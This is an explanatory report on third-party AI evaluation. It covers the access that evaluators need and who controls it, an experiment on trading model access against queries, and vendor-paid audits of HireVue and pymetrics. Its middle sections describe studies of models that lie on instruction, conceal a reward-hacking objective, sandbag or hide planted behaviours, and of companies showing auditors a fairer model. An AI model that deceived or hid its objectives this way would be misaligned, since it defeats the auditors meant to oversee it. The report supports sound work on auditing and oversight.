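# What data third-party AI evaluators need and who controls access to it

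## What an evaluator has to see, and who can withhold it

In a third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), a person or organisation outside the company that developed an AI system examines it. The evaluator may test how the system behaves or check whether the developer's statements about it are true. Evaluators include journalists, academics, private firms, non-profit organisations and government institutes. They examine systems such as software that ranks job applicants, social media feeds and the large models behind chatbots. Where a law or contract calls the work an audit, the evaluator is called an auditor.

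A third-party evaluator has less reason than the developer to judge an AI system favorably, but starts with almost no evidence about it. The developer has the system, the records and the staff who know how it works, so in many cases the developer decides what the evaluator sees.

Four organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do on their own over long tasks and reviews companies' risk assessments. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive their developers or users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before a model's release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work under agreements with companies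 including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### What evaluators may need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of material that a company could give an evaluator access to, from the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The main kinds help evaluators answer different questions.

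| What the evaluator needs | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The model as sold | How the product treats its users, and whether a determined user can get round its safeguards |
| The model without safeguards | What it could do if the safeguards failed |
| The model's internals | Why it gives the answers it gives, and whether it has abilities that its answers do not reveal |
| Training data | Whether the developer used biased, illegal or copyrighted material, and whether test questions leaked into training |
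| Usage logs | How often the system fails in real use, and for whom |
| Internal test results | What the developer already knew, what it did about it, and what nobody has tested |
| Documents | Whether the company followed its own rules when it decided to release |
| Staff | Whether practice matches the documents |
| Computing power | Whether a result holds up over many repeated tests |
| Time | Whether problems appear that a ready-made test would miss |

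Evaluators also need time, which is easy to overlook. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team can run its existing tests in a few days, but it can hardly design new ones for that particular model, find the bugs in them and run them again.

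### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some intermediate information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or run computations on the model's full internals, including its weights, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, internal test results, usage logs, documents and staff.

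The boundaries between access levels differ slightly from paper to paper. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this chain of thought from users. Charnock and colleagues treat seeing it as an optional addition to black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box access.

Much of the case for giving evaluators more than black-box access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). As far as was publicly known then, outside audits of the leading commercial models had relied on queries and summary documents. Casper and colleagues raised several objections to this approach. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter and will tend to miss failures that only rare inputs trigger. They also cannot study the model apart from the filters around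 it, so they may not know whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that someone could remove. And a developer that learns the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot shifts its answers to suit users who say they are conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect answers and look for a pattern, but one with access to the internals can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model will not pander in this way than any number of unremarkable answers. Fine-tuning similarly helps auditors, because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training and bring back abilities that the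 developer had only suppressed.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box access. They hold that every auditor should have at least this access, and that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. An output indisputably comes from the system being tested, whereas code and training data are less conclusive evidence of how the finished product behaves. The same test also works on products that different companies built in different ways, costs less to repeat and does not expose trade secrets. They accept that such a test cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

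The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they address different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur want a standard test that a regulator could apply to many firms, and use New York City's hiring law as their case study. Casper and colleagues worry more about a model doing something harmful that nobody has yet seen it do. Outputs will reveal that a hiring tool favours one group, but no finite set of queries can prove, without further assumptions, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), takes much the same position. It says inputs and outputs may be enough to study discrimination, and reports commenters' view that judging the damage from malicious use could require much more. Researchers have since tried to measure how much difference access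 makes.

Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models still had only the access of an ordinary user, while a few had early or privileged access.

### Three routes to the evidence

The company can grant access, a law or court can compel it, or outsiders can collect the evidence themselves.

Evaluators can usually access model weights or unreleased models only if the developer grants it. The terms are in contracts that the public rarely sees. The developer can influence the evaluation's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes, and it can decline to renew access.

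The law can require a company to give access, but only within the limits legislators set. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms and search engines to share data with approved researchers. New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. Liability rules may entitle a person who sues over harm to see the company's evidence. Cen and Alur note an exception in California's privacy law, which calls for risk assessments but doesn't require businesses to disclose trade secrets in them. How much access such laws give evaluators to frontier developers is a newer question.

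Outsiders who collect their own data need no permission. They can query a public product, open test accounts or scrape web pages (copy them automatically). But they see only what the product shows, and they run legal risks because a company may accuse them of breaking its terms of service, infringing copyright or getting round technical controls. The US Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* may have narrowed how far the main federal computer-crime law applies to scraping, but NTIA found that the ruling had not ended researchers' fears. Several commenters to the agency asked for a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who study AI risks in good faith.

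### Why companies limit access

Companies have serious reasons for holding material back, and an honest company has them as much as one with something to hide.

Almost every request for usage logs raises privacy concerns, because the logs can contain users' medical worries, business plans or family quarrels. Testing a lending system for discrimination may also require personal data about applicants. Neither the users nor the applicants agreed to let an evaluator read this information. Under European data protection law, even regulators may use personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

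Giving evaluators access can also expose trade secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the core of the product, and nobody can be sure of getting the copy back. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator with less access could still work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities the model returns. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

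Companies also have security reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator mount a cyberattack, and a precise account of how a safety filter fails also shows how to defeat it. For the same reason, companies withhold some details of how people might misuse their models to make biological or chemical weapons. A leak can do permanent harm, including to customers and strangers who had no say in the arrangement. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Supervising visitors takes up the time of staff who know how to keep sensitive material safe, and a long evaluation may interfere with a release date.

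Other industries handle comparable dangers. Casper and colleagues note that financial auditors read confidential records under contract and professional rules, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has 300 or more inspectors who visit nuclear sites. AI evaluators could likewise work on company premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than evaluators do, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. These precedents address much of the worry about how an evaluator handles sensitive evidence, but they don't settle who chooses that evidence. A company that controls how evidence is handled usually also controls which evidence the evaluator gets.

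### Why more data does not cure selection

Suppose a company runs ten AI products with equal traffic. Nine of them fail in 0.1% of uses, and the tenth fails in 5%. The true failure rate across the company is the average:

(9 × 0.1% + 1 × 5%) / 10 = 0.59%

The company gives an evaluator logs from nine of the ten products. It may have a decent reason for withholding the tenth product's logs; perhaps hospitals use that product and the logs contain patients' details. But the tenth product causes 85% of the failures, so the evaluator finds a failure rate of 0.1%, about a sixth of the true rate.

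Reading more of the selected logs makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong number. The usual 95% margin of error around 0.1% is about 0.06 percentage points with 10,000 logs and about 0.006 points with a million. An estimate from 1,000 logs drawn at random from all ten products would typically be off by about a quarter of a percentage point, but the errors would fall on both sides of the true rate of 0.59% and shrink as the sample grew. Even 250 random logs would typically give an estimate at least as close to the true rate as the million selected ones.

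Changing the burden of proof does not help either. Cen and Alur propose that auditors treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption determines who has to prove what. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 0.5% and the company's true rate is higher. If the evaluator must prove that the company exceeds the limit, logs from the nine products will almost never be enough. The company also passes if it must prove that it stays below the limit, because the same logs will support that claim, more strongly with every batch.

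Every log in the example is genuine, but the example still shows selective disclosure, which means giving an evaluator or the public a true but unrepresentative part of the evidence. Black-box testing avoids some of this because evaluators write their own inputs, but the company may still choose which products and model versions they can query.

### Four points of control

How much a company can influence an evaluation depends on who picks the evaluator, who picks the evidence, who can check that the evidence is complete, and who can edit the report.

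A company that picks its own evaluator can favour a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Cen and Alur reserve the term "third-party" for auditors whom the company did not hire, and call the hired ones "external". Even an evaluator the company did not hire may depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

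Whoever supplies the computing power for an evaluation has a share in choosing the evidence, which includes the products, the model versions, the period and the records. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the UK led the testing; the published record does not show Kenya running any model. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources behind them had at most partial independence.

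To check completeness, the evaluator in the example would need a list of all ten products, or a total traffic figure to compare with the logs. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. Their remedies include drawing logs at random, protecting whistleblowers, and comparing a company's use of computing power with the training runs it has declared. They want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. They concede that the strongest form of assurance, meant to catch even deliberate concealment, is not yet feasible.

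Editing is the last stage, and freedom to publish does not correct a bad selection, so an evaluator who could publish everything about the nine products would still report 0.1%. A company can fairly ask to correct a factual error or remove a detail that would help attackers. But a broad redaction right, the contractual power to remove information before publication, could also let it remove an unwelcome conclusion. Governments can keep findings from the public too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the US center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

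## An experiment on how much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors access to a model's internals, and Cen and Alur replied that outputs are often enough, but both papers relied mainly on principle and examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure the difference that access makes. They varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the computing power, and recorded how well the audit went with each combination. The results were rather different for each of the three kinds of audit they tested.

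### How the experiment works

The auditor in the experiment is a small neural network, which the authors call a probe. It receives whatever an auditor with a given level of access could see, and it produces an estimate or a verdict. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. Choose what the audit should find out, and a score for how well the auditor does.
2. Collect many examples for which they already know the right answer.
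3. Fix a level of access, a number of queries and a probe size. Train the probe on some of the examples and score it on others that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for every combination on a grid, trying several probe designs at each point and keeping the best.
5. Draw curves through the combinations that reach the same score, like contour lines on a map.

Access increases in steps, starting with a probe that uses only the model's answer. The next step adds the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer. Later steps add the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the one closest to the output. Each step adds a new part to the probe and leaves the older parts unchanged, so an auditor with more access keeps everything that an auditor with less access had learned.

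The curves show how many more queries an auditor needs when it can't see the model's internals. Suppose an auditor with 1,000 queries and no access to the internals scores as well as one with 100 queries and access to one hidden layer. For that audit, at that score, an auditor who can see the layer needs a tenth as many queries. If the score without access stays lower however many queries the auditor sends, more queries can't replace access to the layer.

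The authors use two scores. The first, mean absolute error (MAE), is the average distance between the probe's estimates and the true values, so lower is better. If the true values are 0.10 and 0.30 and the estimates are 0.15 and 0.20, the errors are 0.05 and 0.10, and the MAE is 0.075.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probe separates two classes, such as lies and honest replies. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The share of correct verdicts also depends on how common lies are and what score the auditor requires to call a reply a lie, so an AUROC of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of verdicts are right.

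In this experiment, "computing power" means only the size of the probe, which ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Evaluators of frontier models need computing power mostly to run the model itself, many times and on long tasks. The experiment did not vary the computing power available for that.

### Measuring a fairness gap

The fairness gap in this task is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Bias audits under New York City's hiring law use a similar comparison.

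Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that output yes or no) on artificial data with five input features, one of which marked the group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others, using 4 to 100 queries per classifier.

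Extra queries reduced the error much more than extra access did. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the MAE by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to all the hidden layers, instead of only the answers, cut it by just 0.01 to 0.03.

The reason is simple. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain everything the auditor wants to know. The difficulty is that a few answers give a poor estimate of an average. Take an auditor who sends n queries, half for each group, to a model that says yes about half the time. If the auditor simply subtracts one average from the other, the typical error is

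√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

or 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100. A look inside the model does little to shrink this error.

Larger probes also helped, by 0.02 to 0.10 depending on the number of queries, but the experiment's design probably explains much of this gain. With 100 queries, the probe in the main analysis took 5,450 numbers as input, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide. An auditor who knows to subtract two averages needs almost no computing power to do it.

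The curves also somewhat overstate how well a real auditor would do. The researchers ran every combination 64 times and plotted the best run, which they picked using the test examples themselves. A real auditor gets one attempt and does not know the true answer. This matters less for comparing resources, since every combination had the same advantage.

### Catching a developer who swaps the question

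In the second task, the auditor asks how the model treats a particular loan applicant, and the developer cheats by sending back the model's response to a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision. The probe has to distinguish these responses from honest ones.

The researchers again used small classifiers with five inputs, this time 1,500 of them. For each query, they looked for substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real one, and picked the closest. They trained the probe on about 1,050 classifiers, using between 1 and 1,400 queries to each, and then used it to judge responses from classifiers that weren't in the training set.

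With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power the auditor had. A bare "yes" could be honest from one model and false from another. To detect the lie, the probe would have had to learn about the unfamiliar model itself, which it could not do from more examples of other models.

Access to a model's internals raised the average score. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. That average includes auditors with a single query per model, who were close to guessing at every level of access. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it contains details of the applicant that are missing from later layers. If those details do not match the applicant in the query, something is wrong. More queries also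 helped once the probe had access to more than the prediction, but only up to about 100 per model.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers simply swapped in the nearest applicant with the opposite decision. Such applicants tend to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so an auditor who could see the raw score caught the swap almost every time.

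Even the careful developer in this task is fairly easy to audit, because it feeds the wrong input to the right model and then hands over a true record of what the model did. A dishonest company might forge the record or run a separate model for auditors. Goyal and colleagues reason that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping one answer, which is plausible, but they did not test it. An auditor facing such a company would want proof that the tested model is the deployed one.

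### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four real language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For example, when told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's input contained the question and the reply but not the instructions.

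The average AUROC across the four models was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The 0.90 includes some grey-box access, because the auditor also saw a summary of the probabilities the model gave to the words of its reply. The text of the reply alone gave 0.86. Deeper layers added little on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These are averages over all 64 runs, so they don't share the problem with the plotted curves.

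The averages hide large differences between the models.

| Model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
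| Average | 0.727 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On Mistral, an auditor without access to hidden layers needed only about 1,000 transcripts (scoring 0.856) to match an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, or roughly ten times the data. On Gemma, it needed about thirty times the data. On Llama and Qwen, even thirty times the data was not enough, and on Qwen the gap remained large. Some of the shortfall may come from repetitive data. Each statement appeared in 6 to 12 transcripts per model, so the first 3,000 transcripts included every statement set aside for training, and the later ones only repeated them.

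One hidden layer helps so much partly because the model had the instruction to deceive in front of it when it replied, and the layer can carry traces of that instruction even though the auditor never saw it. The probe's text input was also very poor. It consisted of compressed word counts that didn't record word order, and the probe had no store of facts to check the reply against. Such facts would help because Liars' Bench kept only statements that the model could answer correctly when not asked to deceive, so a wrong answer here is nearly always a lie. An auditor with an encyclopedia should catch most of these lies from the text alone. The exchange rates therefore apply to this weak method of analyzing text, and an auditor with a better one would need the internals less.

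Checking facts works less well when a model lies about its own beliefs, and the probes were also less accurate on such lies. The experiment tested them on three new kinds of lie. In the first, a user announces a plan to do harm and the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model deliberately picks a wrong answer to such a question, and in the third it misdescribes its own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For the deliberately wrong answers it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance.

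More resources sometimes lowered scores on new lies. For auditors who could see hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on these lies by 0.015 to 0.028, although it helped in some cases. On Llama's wrong answers, the score fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with full access. The probe probably overfit, learning to detect a model obeying an order to lie rather than lying in general. Llama's scores fell least on lies about its own character, where the instructions could also tell it to lie. An evaluator looking for deception in a frontier model usually does not know what form it will take, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to what such a probe would achieve.

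### Searching a model for something hidden

Probes are trained to detect one thing that the researchers chose in advance. Human auditors often have to work out what to look for, and the evidence on access is more mixed in their case.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward hack (exploit flaws in the scoring system used in training instead of doing what its developers wanted) and to conceal this. Four teams that had not been told about the hidden objective then investigated the model, and three found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

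This is the most direct comparison of human auditors under different access, but it covers only one model and one team without access. The teams with access had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also included no harmless models, so it doesn't measure how often a team would wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless decoys. Auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified one correctly after 160 hours of work with outputs and internals, and two once they could also train the models.

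Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got different results in a larger test, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if one of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

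With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only inputs and outputs. A helper model wrote many different openings for a text, and the audited model continued them. The next two best tools worked in a similar way. Tools for reading or altering internals did worse than all three. On the models that were easiest to audit, the tools for internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One of them, which altered the internals to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because models then reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated them. On the hardest models, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

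The agent often failed to use good clues in the model's internals. For example, one model cheated on coding problems by writing the test answers into its code. A tool that reads internals picked out features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have followed the clue.

The best tools in *AuditBench* got their advantage from a second AI model and a great many extra queries, so data and computing power helped more than access to internals in this case. An ordinary customer might not be able to do the same, because some of these tools need permission to write the beginning of the model's reply or to bypass the chat format, which a normal chat window does not offer. The agent also lacked the models' training data, which may have helped the successful teams in the 2025 game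 as much as the weights did.

### When the company shows the auditor a different model

Extra queries are useful only if the answers come from the system the public uses. A company can answer an auditor with a fairer model than the one it applies to its customers, a practice researchers call fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, used the word more narrowly, for justifying an unfair model with an explanation taken from a fairer one. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that such explanations also hold up on new cases, which makes them hard to detect.

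*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor whose only source is the company's own audit interface cannot detect fairwashing. The company sees the queries and knows how the auditor will measure fairness. If its real answers would fail, it looks for answers that would pass and sends those instead. The auditor has nothing to compare them with. Sending more queries only measures the wrong model more precisely, much as a million selected logs give a more precise but still wrong failure rate.

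The proposed remedy is a second source of data that the company does not control, such as the public website. In the simulation, a model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, far below the 80% that the auditor required. The simulated company passed the audit by changing about a third of the negative answers for women to positive ones on the audit interface alone. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries to compare the interface with what ordinary users saw, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 such checks, it detected the manipulation practically every time.

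The second source can be imperfect. The auditor in the simulation had to guess each person's gender from a first name and was right 94.2% of the time. But the auditor must get that accuracy figure from somewhere other than the company. Otherwise, the company can understate it, and the auditor will attribute the manipulated answers to bad guesses.

An auditor can also use private knowledge of what the right answers should be. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this works only if the company does not know what the auditor knows, because otherwise it can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Even when the auditor's data was private, the companies in their tests could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. For the easy task of recognising a smile in a photograph, the gap a company could hide shrank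 to nothing as the auditor's data grew to 5,000 examples. In the other three cases, which covered two harder tasks, a company could still hide some of the gap, because even good models make more mistakes on those tasks and a few false answers do not stand out.

Large models make the problem worse because they are flexible enough to give an auditor false answers with little loss of accuracy. For that reason, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), by Augustin Godinot and colleagues, recommends that regulators get more than black-box access. The case of the swapped loan applicants also supports this recommendation, since the answers to the probe could not by themselves show whether the developer was honest.

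### What an auditor can trade

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use exchange rates to negotiate. A company that refuses to open its model's internals might offer more queries or computing power instead. An auditor measuring a fairness gap hardly needs the internals, which companies worry most about sharing, so this looks like a good trade as long as the auditor can confirm that the answers are genuine.

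Accepting more transcripts in place of full access is much riskier for lie detection. If a regulator used results from Mistral to set the rate at ten transcripts for one, an auditor of Qwen would have far too few. The auditor also can't calculate the right rate for a new model without the full access that the company is refusing. And if the auditor doubts the company's honesty, a few dozen checks against an independent source are more useful than thousands of queries through the company's interface. An agreement on access would therefore have to specify the source of the data as well as the amount.

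Many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study how a company could exploit this in *Adversarial Multiplicity*. One way is to edit a finished model. On four standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending, they could reverse the decision for any one person, with a single exception, while keeping the model's overall error within 1% of the original's. Black-box tests miss such an edit, but an auditor with the code and training data can find it.

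The other way is to train many ordinary models and keep the one that decides a disputed case in the company's favour. This changes fewer decisions, but it is far harder to catch because the company uses the model it shows, and an auditor who retrains it from the disclosed code and data gets exactly the same model. To catch this, Chou and colleagues recommend that companies register in advance which models they will try and how they will choose among them.

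## Hiring-tool audits commissioned by the vendors: HireVue and pymetrics

A commercial auditor has to negotiate access with the company, whereas the researchers in the experiments above could set the auditor's access at any level. HireVue and pymetrics, two American companies that sold employers software for scoring job applicants, negotiated access with their auditors in the spring of 2020 and made the audit results public in early 2021. Both companies paid their auditors. HireVue's auditor mostly read documents and talked to people, while the pymetrics auditors read the company's code and ran it.

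### HireVue: documents and interviews

HireVue records applicants as they answer interview questions on a webcam, and some also play short psychological games. More than 700 companies used its products by early 2021, according to VentureBeat, though only about 20% of customers used the automated scoring (Fortune (2021)). The rest had people watch the videos. After drawing heavy criticism for scoring applicants partly on their facial movements, HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

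ORCAA audited one use of one HireVue product, the ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software scored applicants in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. The audit did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue built around a client's own measures, such as sales (ORCAA, *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, 2020).

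ORCAA read HireVue's documentation, then asked stakeholders how the software could fail and how that would affect them. The stakeholders included HireVue staff, one client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. ORCAA and HireVue then agreed on the most serious concerns, and HireVue drew up a list of fixes. The auditors did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected.

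This approach did turn up a problem with the videos, about 5% of the total, that HireVue set aside for human scoring because they seemed to contain too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the share set aside differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. ORCAA left open whether those applicants did better with the algorithm than with a human reviewer.

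ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." It took HireVue's word for which fixes were complete.

### What HireVue announced

HireVue (2021) quoted that conclusion in a press release and called the audited case "representative." ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall," and had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one. The press release mentioned early-career hiring but left out ORCAA's statement that this was not a comprehensive audit. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, claimed that the audit covered a "representative pre-built assessment." That claim is more defensible, because an assessment can be typical of the ready-made products without being typical of the whole business. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised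 the audit.

VentureBeat found that readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could open the eight-page report and compare the two texts, though HireVue maintained that it had made the report public. While the press was paying attention, the favourable quotation was much easier to find than the caveats. By April 2022, anyone could download the report from the company's website (HR Brew, 2022).

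### pymetrics: code, data and a published contract

Applicants to a pymetrics client played twelve online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the games of 50 to 100 of the employer's best staff, and the model recommended applicants who played similarly. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group," usually more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal numbers from each racial and gender group. The model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If pymetrics could not find a model that passed, it released none.

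Four researchers at Northeastern University, led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson, checked whether pymetrics did this. They wrote *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) with four pymetrics employees, who did not write the audit's methods or results. They called it a cooperative audit, in which a willing company gives outsiders privileged access to its systems. Wilson also published the contract and the budget in *Algorithm Audits*, which is rare in a field where nondisclosure agreements cover almost every report.

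Under their contract, pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 as a grant in three instalments. According to Wilson and colleagues, the university received all of the money before pymetrics received the findings, an order the contract allowed but didn't require. The researchers had considered working for free, but decided that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them.

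Pymetrics could not edit the report or stop its publication, but it could read it 30 days in advance and have proprietary information removed. If the findings were negative, the company could begin fixing the problems in that time and have the fixes mentioned in the report. The researchers removed the section on how pymetrics trains its models from the public version of the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), at the company's request. The joint paper includes a less detailed account. These terms were fairly generous to the auditors, but not everyone in the field would have accepted them. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before release.

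The researchers received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template and seven came from real client projects. Of those seven, pymetrics picked five at random from the previous six months and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. Only the seventh came with the data behind its model, so the researchers spent most of their time on it. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, and afterwards watched an employee build and release a model. They assumed that the company was acting in good faith and had shown them the code and data it really used.

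The audit addressed five questions.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as pymetrics describes? | Read the code | Yes, for five racial or ethnic groups and two genders |
| Do models use race or gender as an input? | Read the code and checked the training data | No, only the bias test uses them |
| Can a client trick the system into releasing a biased model? | Fed it manipulated data about a client's staff | No attempt succeeded |
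| Can a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | Examined the release procedure | The software would not prevent it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer offer reasonable protection |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data distort the bias test? | Filled the gaps by other methods and repeated the test | Some groups had different patterns of missing data, but the model still passed |

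The auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics, although the contract had mentioned one possible test, which used training data made up entirely of white men. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits they had set out.

The researchers had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. The company had been interested in such combinations, but feared legal trouble if it gave up some accuracy to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise. The researchers also did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

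The audit's most important omission was the yearly check in which pymetrics said it compared its models' results for real applicants, although the work plan had included a walk-through of the company's review of live models. The auditors could not confirm that the bias group resembled the applicants for a given job, and they called the yearly check a reasonable safeguard in case the group did not.

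### How much credit a narrow audit earns

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compared the two audits and found the pymetrics audit much more thorough, though that audit gave no bias figures for finished models. Under clear professional standards, the HireVue work might count only as a case study or a review. Brookings also pointed out that the academics who audited pymetrics had other income, while ORCAA, which audited HireVue, depends on such contracts for income. Two cases can't show that funding explains the difference in thoroughness, especially as ORCAA says it uses much the same process for its other clients.

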